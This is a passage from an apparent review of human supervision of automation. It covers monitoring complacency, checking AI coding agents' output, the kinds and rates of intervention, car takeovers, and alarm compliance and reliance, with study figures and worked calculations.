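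Suppose a gauge warrants a look every 30 seconds and a fault shows on it for only 10. A supervisor who looks exactly as often as they should will still miss two faults out of three. Parasuraman's participants had the same 33% detection rate under constant reliability. The match is a coincidence, but it shows how little we can tell from a detection rate alone about whether someone was careless.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. They then applied the model to existing data. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties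 than the others, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this improvement inconsistent with complacency, since people growing complacent should have got worse.

The simple rule makes a look less valuable when faults are rare, but the best strategy can still be independent of reliability if missing a fault is so much worse than looking that every look is worthwhile across the range of reliability in question. The best interval then depends on how long a fault stays visible. Faults in a real control room may be thousands of times rarer, which could easily put it outside that range. The finding about improvement is more useful because it suggests that some apparent complacency was inexperience, though people can improve and still look too little.

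In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey accepted that missed faults alone do not show complacency, and that monitoring must be compared with a standard. They replied that later studies had measured attention directly. In one, air traffic controllers who missed a conflict that their automation had also missed had looked at the radar display less than those who noticed it. They concluded that complacency is real and arises when people shift attention from the automation to competing tasks. They found it in both experts and novices.

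This answers only part of the objection. The controllers who missed the conflict looked less than their colleagues, but their colleagues may have been looking more than they needed to. A 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey came closer to answering it. Participants used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and the researchers knew exactly which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis. Participants generally inspected fewer than that, but full verification is the best strategy only if it is worth the time. There is good evidence that people shift their attention away from automation that has been working well. The evidence that they shift it further than they should is weaker, and records of missed faults cannot show whether they do.

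### Checking code that looks right

People who supervise AI coding agents usually inspect finished work instead of watching dials, so whether they look at the right thing matters more than how often they look. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 36 programmers each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a silent defect, which broke a task requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, it had a visible defect, which failed the checks and came with a comment that pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

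Participants easily identified the visible defects, but they found and fixed the silent ones in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). When they failed, it was rarely because they hadn't checked. The table shows how far they got with the silent defects.

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
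| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

When participants tested for a specific risk, they fixed the defect 65% of the time. Without such a test, they fixed it in only 2 of 31 tasks. One task shows why general checks achieved so little. The agent had to total a club member's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work in general terms would not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Better programmers no doubt choose better tests, so some of the difference in fix rates reflects skill. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, and beginners fixed 17%.

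After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the silent defect and gave a rating, the rating was 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they caught the defect than when they didn't (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Participants saw their first-round results before they started the second round, but they ended it almost as confident as before.

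Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too, because mistakes had no consequences for the participants and one of them said the tasks felt low-stakes. It may have been reasonable for them not to check carefully. But someone who knowingly skips a thorough check should be unsure of the result, and these programmers were confident. Their confidence is better evidence of a monitoring problem than the defects they missed. They overestimated how much their checks had established, and a supervisor who does that has no reason to look again.

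Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more informative. These averaged 4.14 for the silent defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they caught. So people have some sense of when they are checking harder than usual, although they are poor judges of whether they have checked enough. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of spending longer, because anyone who finds a defect then has to spend time fixing it.

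### Improving the supervisor's checks

Variable reliability had a large effect in the 1993 experiment, but it is hardly practical, since a designer would have to make good automation worse at intervals. Handing the task back to the operator for a while is more realistic. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in 1996 with the same kind of simulation. All participants detected few failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation. Some then managed the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes, and after the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than those who had never taken over. Bainbridge had recommended a period of hands-on control in every shift to preserve skill, and it seems to help attention as well. The experiment followed people for less than an hour after the manual period, so it doesn't show how often they would need one.

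Seeing automation fail also makes people check it more. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, some participants saw the diagnostic aid fail during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail later inspected more of the relevant readings, but they were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when the aid eventually gave one.

With the coding agent, the effect of a failure seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible one. A system that planted obvious errors to keep its users alert would have to do so very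 often.

Feedback on missed defects may work better. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. They did not check more often, but they targeted their tests better and interpreted the evidence better. One said that failing a task they had felt sure about suggested there might be a trap in the questions. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice with the tasks could account for some of the gain.

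Another approach is to monitor the supervisor, so that a system can prompt people whose attention has lapsed. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements, heart rate, breathing, typing and cursor movements. No heart or breathing measure distinguished the defects that people caught from those they missed. Across all participants, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they caught a defect, but the pattern was reversed among the 16 who caught one and missed one. A warning system built on the first result would have prompted some of those 16 at the wrong time. Pauses in typing were more promising. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 42.5% where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A system that treats activity as a sign of attention would therefore tend to prompt people on the tasks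 where they caught the defect.

Designers can also make looking easier. When Eisma and colleagues put the fastest dials in the middle of the display, people's looks followed bandwidth much more closely than when those dials were in the corners. People also caught slightly more of the crossings, 53% rather than 48%. For code, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a system could state what its passing checks establish and highlight untested requirements, though they have not tried this.

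Finally, a designer can reserve people's attention for the cases most likely to need it. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in the experiment was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. This avoids asking people for checks they would not make carefully. The policy depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, because nobody would see its confident mistakes.

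## Intervention: when and how often the supervisor steps in

Sending a doubtful case to a person helps only if the person can still change the outcome. Interventions range from pressing a stop button to ruling out a route an hour before any train needs it.

### Kinds of intervention

Supervisors can step in before, during or after the machine acts, and they can take back some or all of the work.

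| Kind | What the supervisor does | Railway signaller | User of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint in advance | Limits what the machine may do later | Places a reminder over a signal | Bars the agent from a folder |
| Override | Replaces one of the machine's decisions | Sets a different route before the software acts | Rejects a proposed command and picks another |
| Correction | Gives the machine better information and lets it carry on | Enters a timing pattern for an extra train | Tells the agent it has misread the task |
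| Interruption | Pauses or stops the machine | Disables the software over one section of track | Presses stop |
| Takeover | Does the task by hand | Takes a train out of the system and routes it | Writes the code |

These kinds of intervention overlap in practice. A driver who brakes while the car is steering and keeping its distance usually interrupts the system and takes over from it with one action. Someone who switches the automation off goes further and chooses manual control.

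*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats stopping and resuming as the simplest kind of intervention. It argues that a good interface should also suggest possible steps, help people reverse unwanted effects and let them end the intervention.

Even stopping an agent can be complicated. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that designers must decide whether an interrupted agent aborts at once or finishes its current step, and how it rolls back what it has just done. An agent halted midway through renaming 200 files may leave a worse mess than one that finishes.

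### Does frequent intervention show distrust?

The intervention rate in a log doesn't show whether a supervisor is preventing problems or fixing them. Suppose two rail signallers each step in three times an hour. One knows that the software will send an early empty train into a busy station, so she sets another route first. The other notices such conflicts only when trains are already standing at signals, and then resolves them by hand.

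We also can't tell from the log which signaller trusts the software more. The first may trust it completely except at three places where she knows it goes wrong. The second may distrust it everywhere but be too busy to act sooner, or he may have trusted it for too long.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people working alongside agents that operate websites, separates how often people intervene, how much of the work they do, when they step in and whether they hand control back. In a task of 40 actions, for example, two people might each intervene three times. One takes a single action each time and hands control back. The other does the same twice, then takes over for the last 18 actions. Both have an intervention frequency of 3/40, but the first person has done 3 of the 40 actions and the second has done 20. The second has also failed to hand control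 back once in three times. These measures distinguish someone who steers the agent from someone who gives up on it, but they don't show whether an intervention prevented a problem or repaired one, because that requires knowing the state of the task beforehand.

People also intervene for reasons unrelated to how well the machine is working. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partly automated cars on real roads. Drivers were turning in 4,192 of them, changing lanes in 2,581, and stopping for a red light or similar control in 3,090. Together these make up about 60% of the total, an approximate share because reviewers who relabelled a sample agreed with the original labels only 79% of the time. Still, a count of takeovers per hour would largely measure how many junctions and lane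 changes a route involved, and would be a poor measure of trust unless the researcher first removed the manoeuvres the driver had planned anyway.

### Watching signallers at work

Balfe and colleagues looked for a link between trust and intervention among experienced professionals. A researcher sat beside railway signallers in four British control centres and noted every five seconds what they were doing. She observed each of eight workstations three times, always from 4.30 to 6 p.m., so that nearly the same trains were running. The 24 observations covered 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of the route-setting software.

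| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | under 1% | 21% |

Quiet time meant anything unconnected with signalling, such as reading a newspaper or making tea. The researcher recorded monitoring only when a signaller was doing nothing else.

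Nine per cent of 90 minutes is about eight minutes. An average intervention with the trackerball, which signallers use to set routes, took 8 seconds, so a typical signaller stepped in roughly 60 times. This was routine work, since 21 of the 24 observations had no problems or only minor ones. The three with more serious disruption did not have the highest levels of intervention. The nine per cent figure slightly overstates intervention because it includes keyboard use, and signallers could also use the keyboard to query the software, which is monitoring. But they used the keyboard little.

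Signallers at the same workstation behaved very differently. At one workstation, they spent an average of 35% of the time monitoring, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Balfe and colleagues conclude that how much a signaller monitors and intervenes depends more on the individual than on the workstation. That is plausible, but the same individual can also vary. One signaller worked the same workstation on two days, both reportedly trouble-free, and intervened much more on one than on the other. A stable level of trust probably does not explain that difference.

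After the observation, each signaller rated 19 statements about the Automatic Route Setting (ARS) software on a five-point scale, including "I trust ARS". Balfe and colleagues then classed each signaller as a low, medium or high intervener relative to the others at the same workstation. They excluded the most disrupted sessions and the repeat observations, which left 19 people.

The eight low interveners rated the software more favourably than the five high interveners on seven statements. They reported more trust overall, and were more likely to agree that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions. They also rated its feedback and reliability higher, found it less unpredictable and had more faith that it would cope with unfamiliar situations. Signallers with a lot of quiet time also found the software easier to understand and had more confidence in decisions they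 were unsure about. Answers did not differ significantly between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little.

The link with intervention is suggestive at best. Seven of the 19 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about one, but the same 13 people supplied all the answers. Two or three high interveners who happened to dislike the software could have produced several of these results by marking it down on many statements. The strongest result has a p-value of about 0.016, and a strict correction for 19 tests would require about 0.003. The sample also included a signaller who had chosen to work without the software, so the actions counted as his interventions were his normal work.

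Even if the difference is real, trust may not be its cause. Signallers filled in the questionnaire after the observation, and someone who had just spent 90 minutes correcting the software might well rate it lower. Understanding the software could also reduce intervention directly, because a signaller who can predict it knows when it will make the right choice and needs fewer precautionary overrides.

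Balfe and colleagues emphasise that, unlike in laboratory studies, understanding separated the groups better than the software's competence did. But the signallers largely agreed about its competence. They thought it worked well in normal running and badly during disruption, and most considered it less capable than themselves. Because nearly all of them shared this belief, it cannot explain why some intervene more than others, though it may explain why they all intervene.

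The lack of a link with monitoring is also weak evidence. The groups were so small that a difference generally had to exceed one standard deviation to be significant. Total monitoring time may also be the wrong measure. In a pilot study, the researchers saw signallers sit up with a hand on the trackerball and watch one spot while they waited for the moment to intervene. At other times, the signallers sat back and watched the screens less closely. A signaller who distrusts the software at one junction might watch that junction intently without monitoring more overall.

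Balfe and colleagues count interventions as disuse of the automation. That seems wrong for an override that prevents a delay the software would have caused. An intervention is disuse only if the software would have done at least as well on its own.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks permission before each action by default, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users did this more often in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750. Yet more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with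 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more, so interruptions don't necessarily show distrust. Anthropic attributes the pattern to a different way of supervising. A new user who checks each action before it happens rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when something goes wrong, which is a move from consent to veto on the ten-level scale.

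The two rates also measure different things. A new user who refuses a proposed action has intervened without interrupting a turn, so total interventions may have fallen with experience even though interruptions rose.

Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic gives some of them itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. The default settings push new users towards step-by-step approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. Selection could also matter, because only people who like the agent enough to keep using it reach 750 sessions.

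Longer turns would also raise the interruption rate per turn, because they give the user more time to step in. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long as new users' turns, experienced users interrupt no more often per minute of work. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% last over 45 minutes, so the rate per turn combines turns that give users very different amounts of time to interrupt.

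Anthropic takes the rising interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but it is little evidence of attention during the 91% of turns that nobody interrupted. The technology news site The Decoder reads the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled but remained low.

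Among Anthropic's own staff, however, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This does not contradict the rise among customers, which was found by counting interrupted turns and comparing people with different amounts of experience, rather than by following one company over time. A better agent needs fewer corrections, so the staff figure could have fallen without any change in trust.

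The agent also stops by itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table shows the most common reasons.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
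|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The person had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step | 7% |
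| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The two largest groups of interruptions make up about half the total, and even these do not necessarily show distrust. Someone who interrupts to supply missing context may be clarifying their own vague instructions. The smaller groups include interruptions by people who stopped the agent because it had already helped them enough.

An agent's pauses can lower the interruption rate even when the user trusts it no more and watches it just as closely. If the agent asks which of two databases to use, for example, the user doesn't have to stop it after it chooses the wrong one. A pause also prompts the supervisor to look. But an agent can ask only about the uncertainties it detects, so it won't pause before a mistake it is confident about. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

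Letting an agent run and stopping it later works only if its actions can be undone. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Software is also unusually easy to test before release, so supervisors in other fields may have good reason to keep approving each step.

### Should the person or the machine respond?

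So far the supervisor has been the one who steps in, but a designer can also give that job to a machine. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose a test based on expected value. It needs the chance of a failure, how often the person and the machine each miss failures or raise false alarms, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost is:

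cost = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the chance of a failure, m is the share of failures missed, M is the loss from a miss, f is the false-alarm rate, and F is the loss from a false alarm.

Suppose the chance of a failure is 0.01 and the penalty for a false alarm is 5. The person misses 20% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the machine misses 5% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

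| Who responds | Cost of false alarms | Total if a miss costs 100 | Total if a miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Machine | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The machine gives a lower total loss than the person when the loss from a miss is above 132, so the person is the better choice at 100 and the machine at 200. If failures were ten times rarer, this break-even point would rise to about 1,330, because the machine would raise almost as many false alarms for a tenth of the benefit.

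This calculation does not include trust, but trust can affect the result indirectly, because a supervisor who trusts the automation may look less often and so miss more failures. When a miss costs 100, the person is the better choice only if they miss less than about 25% of failures. Participants in the 1993 flight simulation missed about two-thirds of the failures of steadily reliable automation. At that rate, the person's expected cost would be 0.72, more than twice the machine's. A designer who estimates m from how well alert people detect faults in a short test will therefore give people too many of these jobs.

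The test is most useful for showing which numbers matter, though these are often hard to obtain, especially the cost of a rare disaster. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. The simple version of the test treats each failure as either caught or missed, but a supervisor may notice a failure and still respond too late or do the wrong thing.

### Out of the loop

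People who have stopped controlling a process are often slow to deal with its failures. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that gives advice, helped people and then failed. People took longer to decide after the failure, and the delay was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation, which Endsley and Kiris attributed mainly to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively following a solution they were given. The results depended considerably on how much control people had kept.

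This is why telling people to watch more carefully may not be enough. A supervisor can look at every reading and still understand the situation less well than someone who has had to make decisions from those readings.

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley list two difficulties besides the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described: operators notice a problem later, and they may not know what to do about it. Noticing late makes the other two difficulties worse, because it leaves less time to work out a response and less margin for clumsy control.

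Automation can delay the start of an intervention even further by hiding a fault. The better it compensates for the fault, the worse the situation will be by the time the person has to take over. Kaber and Endsley cite a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot used the rudder to compensate for a gradually failing engine. The pilot was unaware of the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before recovering.

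Kaber and Endsley propose intermediate levels of automation to keep people involved. They had 30 students eliminate targets moving across a screen, at ten levels of automation. The students eliminated more targets when they planned the work and the computer carried it out than when the computer also helped with the planning. This supports leaving the planning to people, at least in that task. But this result concerns how much they got done while the automation was working, so it is only indirect evidence that they would recover better when it failed.

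### Taking back control of a car

Many measurements of takeover come from partly automated cars. At level 2 of the SAE scale, the driver must watch the road throughout and may step in at any time. At level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals them to.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis it cites, of 520 cases, average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In another, of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the mean was 1.14 seconds. The drivers, their tasks and the urgency of the situations varied, so no single number describes how long people need to take over.

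Averages are also misleading because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 12, the average is 3. A car that allows twice the average will still leave the tenth driver without enough time.

Drivers can take over from automation before they are fully ready to drive. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people in a moving simulator answer trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself. When prompted to take over, they did so in 4.13 seconds on average, but their eyes often took more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern, and their steering took up to 30 seconds to settle. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that drivers may be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after they appear to be in control.

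The delay is probably real, but the study's method exaggerates it. The study measured the share of time that drivers looked at the road over a running window of 17 seconds, and estimated when it would reach 70%. If the window covers the preceding 17 seconds, a driver who looked up at once and never looked away would still need about 12 seconds to reach 70%. The steering result is indirect, since it rests on a steering measure that varied more among drivers in the first half-minute than in the second. No emergency followed the takeovers, so the study cannot show how many drivers would have missed one.

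Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 takeovers recorded on real roads in which the driver was simply keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began doing so before the system disengaged. The typical gap was only 0.08 seconds, and braking often switches the system off, so the order partly reflects how the cars work. Even so, an intervention sometimes starts before the log records the change from automatic to manual.

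In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the one ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

A gap of 30 metres that is closing at 5 metres per second gives a time to collision of 6 seconds. In 78.5% of the cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

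This does not mean that drivers made things worse, because some further decline is expected while their braking builds up. If neither car changes speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second. In the example, it starts to rise only when the following car is slowing by more than 5²/30, or about 0.83 metres per second squared, relative to the car ahead. Wang and Zhou cannot tell what would have happened if the system had stayed on. Their data do show that someone who steps in at the last moment needs some margin left for the intervention to take effect.

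The recordings also provide some evidence about when drivers step in. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then used it to predict how a human driver would have handled the moments before. Drivers were more likely to take over if the car was closing on the one ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. This suggests that drivers compare what the car is doing with what they would do themselves. However, comparing the car with the model added little to predictions based on speed and distance, and the model describes drivers in general, not what each driver expected.

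Designers of automated cars must decide how early the car should ask the driver to take over. Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. They propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended times left an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

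Giving drivers more time does not always make them respond earlier. In Schwarz and colleagues' simulator, drivers approaching a motorway exit received three increasingly urgent warnings over 30 seconds. The largest group took over after about 22 seconds, just after the last warning began. These drivers could have responded much sooner but saw no need to. Liang and colleagues also warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

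## Alarms: acting on warnings and relying on silence

Alarms include a car's signal for the driver to take over, a smoke detector's siren, and the warning a doctor sees when prescribing two drugs that interact. An alarm system affects what people do when it goes off. It also affects what they do while it is silent, because someone who expects a warning of any trouble can get on with other work.

Compliance is acting as an alarm indicates. Reliance on silence, which many alarm studies simply call "reliance", is doing nothing because no alarm has sounded. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer suggested that these are separate dimensions of trust in a warning system, and he developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

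A single rating of trust cannot describe someone who trusts a system's alarms but not its silence, or the reverse. A cook may ignore a smoke detector that goes off whenever she makes toast, yet sleep soundly because it has never failed to react to smoke. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes two students who showed the opposite pattern in an experiment. They acted on at least 90% of the alarms, which were nearly always true, but they also intervened at least 90% of the time when the system showed a green light, because more than half of its green lights were wrong.

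Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, distinguish trust in signals from trust in non-signals. They propose that trust explains how people respond only if those people have a salient choice and run some risk by depending on the system.

### Where to set the threshold

Signal detection theory, which also helps designers choose whether a person or a machine should respond to failures, explains why alarms make mistakes. A fault may raise the temperature in a tank, for example, but the temperature also varies when nothing is wrong. The designer has to choose a threshold above which the alarm sounds. A low threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms, and a high one does the opposite. Only a better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once. The theory measures how good a detector is by its sensitivity:

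d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A detector that catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal cases has a d′ of 2.33 + 2.33, or about 4.65, which is very good.

Even so, most of its alarms will be false if faults are rare. Suppose there is a fault in 1 case out of 1,000. In a million cases, the detector catches 990 of the 1,000 faults and gives 9,990 false alarms in the other 999,000 cases. The share of alarms that are true is then

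990 / (990 + 9,990) = 9%

By contrast, the system's silence is almost always correct, with a fault present in only 10 of the roughly 989,000 cases where no alarm sounds. A well-calibrated supervisor would therefore doubt its alarms but rely on its silence.

The table shows what happens if the designer moves the threshold on the same detector, assuming that its measurements follow normal curves.

| False-alarm rate | Faults detected | Alarms that are true |
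|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 2% |
| 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 89% |

Parasuraman and Hancock, in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), made a similar calculation for collision warnings in cars. Their hypothetical system detects 99.2% of impending collisions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If 1 traffic event in 1,000 would lead to a collision, 1 alarm in 6 is true. If only 1 in 10,000 would, 1 alarm in 50 is true. They conclude that a designer must consider how rare collisions are when setting the threshold, because impressive detection figures are a poor guide to how often drivers will find an alarm justified.

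### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

False alarms make an alarm less informative, and misses make silence less informative. If people respond to alarms and silence separately, false alarms should lower only their compliance with alarms, and misses should lower only their reliance on silence.

In a 2001 experiment by Meyer, students judged information on a display with help from a warning indicator, in a task that resembled controlling a production process. Meyer varied how valid the warnings were and how close they were to the information the students were judging. The students partly adjusted to the validity of the warnings but kept responding to worthless ones throughout, and found these especially hard to ignore when the display combined the warning with the information itself. Compliance therefore depends on how warnings are presented as well as on how often they have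 been right.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this more directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic, so looking at it interfered with the tracking. A quarter of the students had no aid. The others had one that gave a spoken alert when it detected a fault, and they knew what kind of mistake it could make.

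| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on which the aid was right | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Alarms that were true | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Silences that were correct | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Average response time to a true alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

As expected, students whose aid missed faults still complied with its alarms, responding as fast as those with a perfect aid, but relied less on its silence. When the aid was correctly silent, they agreed with it only 82% of the time, compared with 92% for students whose aid gave false alarms.

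False alarms affected both responses. Students took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Their tracking was also worse before any alarm had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed faults and roughly 100 to 130 for those with a perfect aid or none. Yet an aid that never misses a fault gives no reason to look at the gauge while it is silent. Dixon and colleagues also cite an eye-movement study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, as showing that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the gauges and away from other tasks.

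One explanation is that false alarms are conspicuous and annoying, so people come to regard the whole system as unreliable. That would be a failure of specificity, because distrust of the alarms would have spread to the silences. Another explanation is that students looked at the gauge early to be ready. The aid sounded on 90% of trials, and nearly half its alarms were false, so students knew they would probably have to read the gauge within seconds. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because looking early should have made responses faster, and responses were slower. Their objection is reasonable, but students may have looked early and still checked again. With only eight students in each group, the experiment is too small to show which explanation is right.

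Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made people rely less on silence, but their design could easily have hidden such an effect. They varied how often faults occurred, so silence was most reliable in the groups that had the most false alarms. Misses therefore mainly reduce reliance on silence, while false alarms probably reduce both reliance on silence and willingness to act on warnings somewhat.

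### Responding to alarms that are mostly false

People who have had many false alarms respond to later alarms slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) studied how fast people respond to warnings that are often false in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

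When some alarms are false, many people respond about as often as the alarms are true. If a quarter are true, they act on roughly a quarter of them. Psychologists call this probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found it in about 90% of their participants. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none.

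Matching the share of alarms one acts on to the share that are true is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. Suppose 30% of alarms are true. Someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, while someone who acts on a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

Average response rates can resemble matching even when few individuals match. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students filled orders for chemicals while an alarm system flagged containers as defective, and the students could send these back or let them pass. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Average response rates rose with the share of true alarms, much as they would under matching. But among the 35 students in the 10%, 30% and 50% groups, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 3 acted on nearly all of them, and 16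 fell in between. Even those in between generally acted on more alarms than they would have under matching.

Whether ignoring alarms is sensible depends on the losses involved as well as the share of alarms that are true. If the supervisor can't check, acting on an alarm pays when

v × M > (1 − v) × F

where v is the share of alarms that are true, M is the loss that acting on a true alarm prevents, and F is the cost of acting on a false one. With 9% of alarms true, M must be about ten times F. An office worker should leave the building for such a fire alarm, because a few minutes outside cost little compared with the danger. The students lost the same number of points for either mistake, so those who ignored alarms that were usually false chose the best strategy. They also had more time for their other work, and students in the three lowest groups filled more orders than the rest.

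The cry-wolf effect can therefore reflect good calibration. It becomes disuse when the losses from missed faults outweigh the trouble of responding, or when people ignore an alarm they could easily have checked.

### Drug warnings in hospitals

Hospital software warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and doctors override most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

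A doctor can override a warning and still heed it. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding was "Will monitor". A doctor who prescribes both drugs and then watches the patient's blood tests has taken the warning seriously, although the software records an override. Estimates of the share of overrides that are inappropriate also vary across studies, from 3.2% to over 90%.

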